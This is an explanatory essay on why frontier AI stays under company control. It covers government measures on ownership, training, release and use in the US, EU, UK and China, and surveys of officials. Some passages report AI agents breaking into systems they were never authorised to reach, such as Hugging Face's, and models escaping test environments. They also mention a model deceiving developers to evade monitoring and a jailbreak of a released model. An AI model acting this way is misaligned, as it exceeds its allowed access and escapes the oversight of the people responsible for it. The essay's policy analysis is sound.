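# Why Frontier AI Remains in the Hands of the Companies That Build It

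## What needs explaining?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies able to train them. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology or law and, when given access to other programs, carry out long tasks on its own as an "agent". Developers train a model by using specialized chips to adjust its billions of internal numbers (the "weights") on vast amounts of data. Training is expensive, which keeps the field small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. All five signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, as did the chipmaker Nvidia (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution"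 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). China also has strong developers, many of them private, which here means not owned by the state and includes publicly traded companies.

Some of the people who run these companies say publicly that their technology could kill vast numbers of people. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The article is about the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, which warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, so the warning is more than a slogan, but lawyers also have a reason to list every possible risk.

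Researchers talk in similar terms. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Trent (2026) recounts this estimate in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* but regards such talk as marketing. Some officials have also begun to sound alarmed. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI was moving towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

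Yet private companies still own these systems, train them and largely decide who may use them and for what. The economist Noah Smith asks why in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He points out that Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. Smith quotes Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy that company.

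The companies do have a reply. An article in Lawfare quotes Anthropic describing its position as "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. This is a reason for a company to build, but it does not explain why a government that has heard the same warnings would leave the company in charge.

### Misuse and loss of control

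Warnings about misuse concern people who do harm using skill that AI supplies. Amodei argues, in an essay that Smith quotes at length in Noahpinion, that mass destruction takes both motive and ability. The few people trained well enough to make a plague rarely want to release one, and the disturbed loner who might want to lacks the training. A highly capable model available to everyone could supply the missing skill. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had foreseen AI capable of producing biological weapons "that could threaten millions," and that biological risks might soon follow the computer security risks that had already arrived.

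Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. It can cause harm that nobody intended. The warning with the shortest timeline dates from September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei put the financial damage at potentially hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected the scale to grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

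Amodei's June essay argues that all future geopolitical strategy must take shape around AI, "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so." This comparison is about power among states. On danger to the public, Amodei compares today's AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, but expects that the most powerful systems may later come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials," "perhaps relatively soon." Part of the alarm is therefore a forecast, and a government could accept it fully and still conclude that the time for drastic action had not come.

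### Four parts of control

Control of AI has four parts: ownership of the model, the decision whether and how to train it, the decision on its release, and the decision about what people may do with it afterwards. Here, builders' control means the developing company's power over all four. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly divides a state takeover into custody, access, release authority and final decision rights. It places outright seizure at the far end of a continuum along which governments have already moved some way.

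Ownership covers legal title to the weights and the company's shares, and with it the right to choose directors. Different parties can hold these rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, while an independent trust elects a majority of the board. Neither holding carries any right to profits. A state that bought a large block of Anthropic's ordinary shares would therefore get a claim on the profits but little control. A state can also have control without ownership, as when aviation regulators ground aircraft without owning an airline.

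Companies make training decisions internally, where outsiders see least. When Anthropic put off a training run in 2026, the public learned of it because Amodei chose to reveal it, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This part of control matters most for the second family of risk. OpenAI's agents broke out during the company's own tests. Anthropic warned investors, in a passage Nolan quotes, that misaligned behavior in internal use could result in "models operating outside of our intended controls." A rule that takes effect only at release would come too late in either case.

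Release is the decision to offer a model to the public, restrict it to chosen customers, or publish its weights, which nobody can then recall. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, from the public and gave it to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The US government later directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of a Mythos model. According to The Cairo Review, it remained unclear who had the authority to settle such a dispute. Release is probably the easiest of the four powers for a state to take over, because governments already have experience holding back unsafe drugs and aircraft.

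Permitted use is different again, because the government is a customer as well as a possible regulator. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Thompson objected to the refusal on the democratic ground that nobody elected Amodei. But evidence about one part of control is weak evidence about the others, because a government may fight hard for the right to use a model as it likes and show no interest in how the company trained it.

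### Terms for state action

Nationalization is the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership. In soft nationalization, companies stay privately owned, but the state increasingly directs them through contracts, testing, security rules or equity stakes. Defense contractors are the usual model for it.

Licensing requires government approval before an activity begins or a product is released. Under pre-release testing, by contrast, government or outside evaluators examine a model before the public can use it but may have no power to stop its release. Licensing also differs from a power to block, which Amodei has proposed for models that fail an assessment. If the government does nothing, the developer can release the model under a blocking power but not under licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology found this weakness in one proposed framework, which required a federal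 office to evaluate every frontier model before release but gave it no power to block one, and allowed the developer to go ahead if the office missed its deadline.

Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters because states such as California and New York have passed their own AI laws, and a federal act could replace them with stricter rules or almost none.

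Regulatory capture is policy that both serves the regulated industry against the public interest and results from that industry's influence. If a company lobbies for a rule that also protects the public, it has exercised influence, but the rule is not regulatory capture.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

Perhaps officials do not believe the danger is real. Amodei concedes that AI resembled the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency to anyone looking only at what it could do a few years ago. Officials might also discount the warnings because of who issues them. Trent, for example, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. If disbelief is the main cause, surveys and private remarks should show officials ranking AI catastrophe well below jobs or energy prices, and governments should spend little on preparing for it. Officials who receive the most technical briefing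 should favor control more than their colleagues do. Smith's own guess is similar: governments have not acted because no one has yet used AI agents as weapons. If so, a focusing event, a sudden and visible disaster that pushes a problem to the top of the political agenda, would change policy fast. If officials say they believe in the danger and still leave the companies alone, that would be evidence against disbelief as the main cause.

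Capture is hard to test because it comes in two versions that predict opposite laws. In the first, the industry spends money to prevent regulation, and it succeeds when no rules are passed. In the second, the leading firms want rules, so long as the burden falls on smaller rivals. Trent reads Amodei's call for a slowdown this way, as a "moat" around the companies already in front. Anyone who does not choose between the versions beforehand can treat any outcome as confirmation. Both versions predict that officials side with the companies where voters want something else, and that donations and jobs go to the people who decide. Where the companies disagree, the outcome should follow the larger spender. If a leading company asked for binding limits on itself and the government declined, proponents of the first version would have to show that other firms had paid for the refusal.

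A third explanation is that officials are afraid of AI but fear something else more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Economic concerns are another reason to continue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames a race among a few tech companies for market share and investors' money, and Smith notes that societies put up with cars, which can also kill crowds, because banning them would wreck the economy. If this explanation is right, we would expect officials to admit the risk openly and cite China or growth as the reason to carry on. We would also expect them to be strict about selling chips to rivals but lenient with companies at home, and to accept limits more readily once a rival accepts them too. But rivalry explains the haste without explaining the private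 ownership. A government that feared losing a race could develop the technology itself, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, so this explanation also needs some reason to think that private firms are faster.

Another possible explanation is that most people in power want to act but the political process prevents them. Amodei observes that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI can go from a toy to something that reorders the economy. If deadlock is the cause, we should find public majorities in favor of regulation, many bills, and few final votes. Bills should fail over side disputes, such as preemption, more often than over whether AI is dangerous. We should also find more action where fewer people can veto it, as in state legislatures, presidential orders, and countries where one party has a parliamentary majority. If those places were equally inactive,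 deadlock in Congress would explain little.

The last explanation is that the state lacks the legal power or the skill to control frontier AI. A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that courts could not settle quickly, as The Cairo Review sets out. Regulators also often lack the information to make good decisions about a complicated industry, and even a willing legislator in 2023 would have struggled to write a useful rule, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. If incapacity is the cause, we should find failed attempts, such as orders struck down by judges, testing offices that missed deadlines or depended on the companies' own staff, and governments that asked for access where one would expect them to demand it. If a state had never tried, we would have little evidence of whether it could.

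These explanations can all be true at once, and some reinforce others. Lobbying money can buy doubt about the danger, and it is more effective in a deadlocked legislature, where stopping a bill costs much less than passing one. The explanations may also apply to different people. A president may be weighing competition with China, while a committee chair has never taken the risk seriously. Or they may apply to different parts of control, with legal obstacles protecting private ownership and disbelief in the danger keeping officials from intervening in training. For the state to take control, officials must believe the danger, want to act on it more than they want other things, get a decision through the political system, and be able to carry it out. Failure at any one of these steps is enough to leave the companies in charge, and finding one failure does not show that the other steps would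 succeed. The harder question is which failure, if fixed, would change who decides.

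## How much control have governments already taken?

Governments have done little about who owns frontier AI but more about how it is released. No government owns a leading developer or decides which models it may train. But by December 2026, five companies had agreed to let US officials test their models before release, and the US government had once cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The European Union could fine developers and have a model withdrawn, and China had been vetting chatbots before launch for three years. Most US federal measures depend on the companies' consent. The main exception relies on powers Congress created to control exports.

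### Ownership

Governments have come closest to owning AI companies by investing in them. Qatar's sovereign fund has bought shares in Anthropic, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, and Chinese city governments have put money into Zhipu, a developer in Beijing. These are minority stakes, which do not let investors choose what a company trains or sells. The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and in early June 2026 Trump showed interest in similar public stakes in the leading AI companies. The Cairo Review interprets this as a sign that the US government has begun to treat these companies as strategic infrastructure.

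Governments have more say over who may buy a developer. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block or unwind the purchase of an AI company, though Google had already bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. The United States screens foreign purchases in a similar way. These powers let governments keep a developer from foreign buyers they object to, but don't otherwise restrict its owners.

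Beijing has far more leverage over private firms than Washington has, but The Cairo Review argues that this gives it less reason to seize them. It can already steer a laboratory through data rules, state purchasing, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance from officials. A nationalized laboratory might lose its best researchers and fall behind. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the Chinese economy. The article suggests calling the policy "state steering" rather than nationalization.

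### Training

For about fifteen months, the US government required developers of powerful AI models to report on how they built them, including safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. President Biden imposed the requirement in an October 2023 executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, giving up a form of control that the government had begun to use. No court had ruled on whether the 1950 law allowed this requirement, so the episode does not prove that the government has this power.

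Two states have since passed reporting laws of their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

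Such a developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework explains how the company identifies and reduces these risks, protects the weights, and decides whether to use a model internally. The developer must also publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, and notify the state of serious incidents. California requires notice within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and New York requires it within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a draft federal bill.

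The rules on internal use are the part of these laws that comes closest to control over training. But each company writes its own framework, so the state mostly enforces promises the company chose to make. Incident reporting also has a gap. Under the state laws, an incident generally counts only if it has caused death, injury or loss of property, or if a model has deceived its developer to escape monitoring. A company whose agents broke into someone else's computers but did little damage might therefore not have to report it.

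The attorneys general of the two states enforce the laws in court, and in New York a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the developers. A violation can cost up to $1 million in either state, and a repeat violation up to $3 million in New York. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. These are small sums for companies of this size, though penalties for multiple violations would add up.

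*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces how legislators and governors weakened stricter versions of these laws. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on the firms that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Some drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement from the final versions. The Illinois legislature has since passed a bill, SB 315, that does require independent audits. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did.

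The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk", and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. These risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, so the Commission can find out about a model while it is still being trained. The developer must also test the model, including through deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these requirements.

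The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start imposing them on August 2, 2026. The maximum for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A company still does not need the Commission's permission to begin a training run.

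The Trump administration has preferred promises. Chief among them is the accord of September 29, 2026, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in its two pages:

- internal controls that track a model's abilities and alignment during training as well as after release, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
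- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently;
- a committee of independent directors who receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

The accord's language about hacking followed incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization after reaching the internet from a test environment. The accord deals with training more directly than any American law does, but it creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

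Five days later, Trump used his own social media platform to announce a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, a task force of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day that he had not said what powers it would have. Its legal basis appears to be only the president's authority to organize his own officials. That authority is enough for the task force to hold meetings and commission studies, but not to create duties for a private company.

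The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It first commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both civilian and military uses), and the control and accountability of models.

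On December 3, the force and the companies agreed on dates for the accord's commitments. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that missed every date would embarrass the White House but break no law. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so they may start work with little to audit against.

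### Release

In the spring of 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos brought the US government close to imposing a real check on model releases. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow the release of models like Mythos only "after they've been proven safe" (quoted by CSIS). An early draft called for 90 days of government access before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

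Trump was due to sign a broader version of Executive Order 14409 on May 21 but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed the narrower order on June 2.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, works in four steps. First, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Second, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold. Third, if it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30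 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners". Fourth, the developer and the government together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their systems early.

The process ends after 30 days without a verdict from the agencies, and a developer that skips it faces no penalty. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered for that ability. The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On August 3, just after that deadline, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported on what was probably the result.

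Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, tests models before release under agreements with individual developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. These tests are broader, covering frontier capabilities and national security in general. But CAISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, and it has no power to block its release. The June order does not name CAISI and gives the central decision to the NSA. The Cairo Review reports that the Commerce Department published a page about the new agreements and soon took it down, which suggests some disagreement inside the government about the arrangement.

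The order does not make government approval of releases a legal requirement. Its section on frontier models ends with a clause that rules out reading it as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The September accord has no approval step either. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer on December 4, 2026, nevertheless described government approval of releases as in effect current practice.

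The claim is more accurate as a description of how companies behave. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access to advanced models and constant consultation around major launches, and The Cairo Review compares this to an informal review before release. A company that has government contracts and needs power and permits has good reasons to go along. Still, "expected consultation" would be a more accurate term than "approval". A company that waits to avoid angering the president, unlike one that needs a license, has no published standard to meet and no formal refusal to appeal, and its obligation could disappear if the mood in the White House changed.

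The government's treatment of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, gives the consultation some force. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, reportedly alerted US officials to a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the government said it believed it had learned of such a method but offered no evidence or specifics. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

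CSIS reports that on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued an export-control directive that blocked access to Mythos and Fable for anyone who was not a US citizen. Export controls normally keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad, but they can also cover foreigners inside the United States. Although the directive did not formally restrict Americans' access, a company that sells a service over the internet cannot easily tell which customers are citizens. Taken literally, the wording would also cover foreign staff at Anthropic.

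The directive is compatible with the June order. The order's clause against licensing says only that its own section creates no licensing power, and the order elsewhere preserves every authority that agencies already hold under other laws. So the government could restrict two AI models under export law the week after it issued the order.

The restriction was temporary, and its full details remain classified or disputed. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, intelligence agencies, White House officials and the company improvising a decision, and predicts that the confusion will lead to a more formal review process. The case is stronger evidence about who controls frontier AI than any of the voluntary agreements, because it shows that the US government can quickly interrupt access to a leading model without a new law and over the developer's objection. It is weaker evidence that the government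 controls the release of models, because the government used a tool built for foreign access, acted on a tip from another company, and had no settled procedure for deciding whether the model was safe.

The directive also showed the limits of every other government's power, because it restricted European and British customers regardless of what their own regulators thought of the model. In the EU, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market if it finds a serious systemic risk, and it can fine a developer that refuses. However, a new model can still go on sale there without prior approval.

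Britain has no law specific to frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models before release if developers agree, but it cannot delay a launch. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It has not passed them, despite winning a large majority in the House of Commons. When Burnham warned of a "tipping point" in November 2026, his government's testers still needed the companies' permission to examine a model. American-style deadlock cannot explain this, because a British government with a majority can usually pass the laws it wants.

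China comes closest to licensing. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials call this a filing, but in practice a chatbot cannot launch without it. The authorities can order a company to correct violations or suspend a service, and other laws on data and cybersecurity allow fines.

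The Chinese review has a different purpose from the one Western safety researchers have in mind. The measures require output to uphold "core socialist values", and a supporting technical standard has companies check that their models refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally, which is where loss of control could begin. They also have not stopped Chinese developers from publishing the weights of many of their best models. China's experience therefore shows that a state can require review before release without losing its AI industry, but it is less informative about whether such a review would catch a dangerous model.

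### Permitted use

Developers write the rules that most users encounter, through terms of service and safeguards in the models, while governments set the outer limits. The June order directs the US attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which was already a crime. The EU bans some uses, including social scoring (rating people by their behavior in ways that lead to unfair treatment), with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. China's content rules govern what a chatbot may say to the public, and its policy on military AI gives the state final authority.

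The US government has put more effort into securing its own use of AI. In May 2026, three months after its public break with Anthropic over military use, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). By early June, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The government is now a powerful customer that can bargain over permitted use without learning much about how the companies train their models. It also has some reason not to slow that training down, because it wants to use the models itself.

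| Jurisdiction | Ownership | Training | Release | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Private; Trump has shown interest in public stakes | No binding rules; voluntary controls and audits under the September accord | Voluntary early access and testing; one temporary export-control directive | Criminal law; contracts for military and intelligence use |
| California and New York (New York from January 2027) | Private | Published risk frameworks that cover internal use | Public report by the time of release; no approval needed | Mostly the developer's own rules, which it must disclose |
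| European Union | Private | Notice to the Commission, testing and risk reduction, with fines | No prior approval; Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | Bans on certain uses |
| United Kingdom | Private; ministers can block takeovers | No specific rules | Voluntary testing | General law |
| China | Mostly private, with some minority state investment | Data rules; steering through computing power and official guidance | Assessment and registration before public launch | Content rules; state has final authority over military use |

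## Do officials disbelieve the danger?

We would expect officials who thought AI might kill millions of people to require more than voluntary tests and safety plans that companies write for themselves. Their inaction is therefore some evidence of disbelief, but they might believe the warnings and still hold back because of the economy, China, a deadlocked Congress or doubts about their legal powers. The more often believers would hold back for such reasons, the less disbelief we can infer from inaction.

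Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from data. Suppose there is a 50% chance at the outset that officials believe in the danger. If they believe in it, they would still hold back 70% of the time because of the other obstacles. If they do not, they would hold back 95% of the time. Once we have seen them hold back, the probability that they believe is:

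(0.50 × 0.70) / (0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.350 / 0.825 ≈ 42%

Inaction has lowered the figure only from 50% to 42%. Now suppose the other obstacles are weak, so that believers would hold back only 10% of the time:

(0.50 × 0.10) / (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.050 / 0.525 ≈ 10%

Inaction is stronger evidence that officials disbelieve the danger when the other obstacles to acting are weaker. Action can be better evidence of belief than inaction is of disbelief. With the first set of numbers, believers act 30% of the time and disbelievers 5%, so seeing officials act would raise the probability that they believe in the danger from 50% to about 86%.

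Low belief is also easy to confuse with low attention or low priority. Belief is the probability of catastrophe an official would give if asked. Attention is the time the official spends on the problem, and priority is what the official would give up to reduce the risk. A senator who puts the risk at 10% but has not thought about it since last year will vote much like one who puts it at zero. So will a senator who thinks about it weekly but cares more about growth. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what officials say when asked and what they do when the evidence changes.

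### What national security practitioners expect

The most detailed answers come from a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology ran between April 30 and July 15, 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports the views of 111 people with experience in fields such as intelligence, military planning, cybersecurity and technology policy. About 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior directors of the National Security Council staff.

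These people do not dismiss the danger. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and 87% of the answers were 10% or higher.

They were less worried about mass death. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance lower, typically between 1% and 5%, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many must therefore expect that AI could escape human control without causing a catastrophe. Even a 1% chance of such a catastrophe amounts to at least 100,000 expected deaths.

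The survey also asked respondents how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and how much of this risk society should accept. Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, 61%, or about 34, put the risk at or above their own limit. This result is more fragile than it looks, because the sample is small and some of the answers were tied. About 25 people put the risk in a higher range than their limit, but about nine chose the same range for both, so their estimates could be slightly above or below their limits.

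The sample also probably overrepresents people who already worried about AI, since they were more likely to accept an invitation. The institute recruited through its professional networks and their referrals, sending 350 invitations and offering $150 for a survey of 30 to 50 minutes. The survey's funder and partner was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in every field) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. If everyone who was invited but did not complete the survey had put the probability of AI escaping human control below 10%, the share at or above 10% would have fallen from 87% to roughly a quarter, which is still a lot of worried practitioners but not a consensus.

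Timing may also have pushed the answers up. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. At the launch event Mauro describes, the lead researcher said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the median answer of 33% does not support this.

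Respondents' policy preferences are the more telling result. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% favored safety and 29% favored speed. Only 12% would "strongly prioritize" safety. Evidently, people can see a one-in-three chance that AI escapes human control and still prefer a compromise, which makes the first Bayes calculation more realistic than the second.

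Some officials may take the danger seriously but see no need to act this year because they expect a clear warning first. When asked whether reliable warnings would come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all fields, 39% of respondents were confident and 39% were skeptical. Many respondents also pointed out that even if a warning comes, the government has no procedure for deciding how to respond.

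Respondents also criticized their colleagues. One wrote of the national security community, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." This is a milder disbelief, about how soon the danger will arrive.

### What lawmakers say

The evidence on Congress is much thinner and consists mostly of public statements. A review published online in January 2026 tried to cover every member. It used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each member's statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score how seriously the member took AGI, threats to humanity's survival, and competition with China. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members. Only about 20 members of Congress, or 4%, seemed to take AGI seriously, and about a third of those worried mainly about China building it first.

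AI-generated scores on scales this vague are noisy, and the creator found at least one mistake in the collected material. Some labels are also debatable. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, was labeled unconcerned about safety, although she had said that AI raises some of the same basic questions as nuclear weapons. The biggest problem is that a member who has never spoken about AGI may think it is nonsense or may just focus on other issues, such as agriculture. The review is therefore better evidence that few members discussed AGI publicly than that few believed in its dangers.

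If ignorance causes disbelief, the members who know most about AI should be the most worried. The review offers some support for this. The most concerned members included Bill Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s; Ted Lieu, who has a degree in computer science; and Don Beyer, who enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies. Beyer has said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction is too much to ignore. But the worry could have come first, since someone who worries about AI has a good reason to study it.

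Lawmakers sound more worried when they discuss AI directly. On April 16, 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Other members asked about pornographic fakes, chatbots that handle sensitive government data, and the technology's energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

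Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared disaster but did not trust Congress to prevent it, and he blamed the institution for the lack of action. According to Rep. Dave Min's office, Frost warned that without sensible safeguards the house would be "on fire" in ten years. The roundtable also had to compete for attention with debates elsewhere in the Capitol that day over surveillance powers, the war with Iran and funding for the Department of Homeland Security.

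ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the risk of extinction since mid-2025. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) puts the total across several countries at 279 lawmakers by March 2026. These are the group's own counts, and they don't show how many lawmakers were persuaded. Britain offers better evidence of belief, because more than 110 lawmakers there have joined the group's coalition, which recognizes superintelligence as a threat to national security. The group also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords. Yet even with this many lawmakers publicly accepting the danger, Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

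The only larger survey of American politicians covers local officials, and it is old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 county, city and township officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with the largest increase among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. In 2023, 55% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative, compared with 35% a year earlier.

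These officials were thinking mostly of surveillance, misinformation and lost jobs, and they have no power over frontier developers. 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. The most useful finding is that Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about what AI would do but differed much more about policy, so a shared view of the danger evidently does not settle what to do about it.

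### The case that AI is a normal technology

Some people have studied the warnings and rejected them. The best-known argument for rejecting them is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. It distinguishes inventing a method from building useful products and from getting people and organizations to adopt them. Even if laboratories invent quickly, organizations change slowly, especially where mistakes can kill. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors. If AI spreads this slowly, society will have time to notice problems and correct them.

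Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence is not the same as power. To do great harm, an AI would need access to important systems, and companies have good commercial reasons not to give unreliable software that access. Companies can also restrict, monitor and audit what an AI does, even if its goals are flawed. To prevent misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor would put much of the defense outside the model. For example, email filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and security teams can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do.

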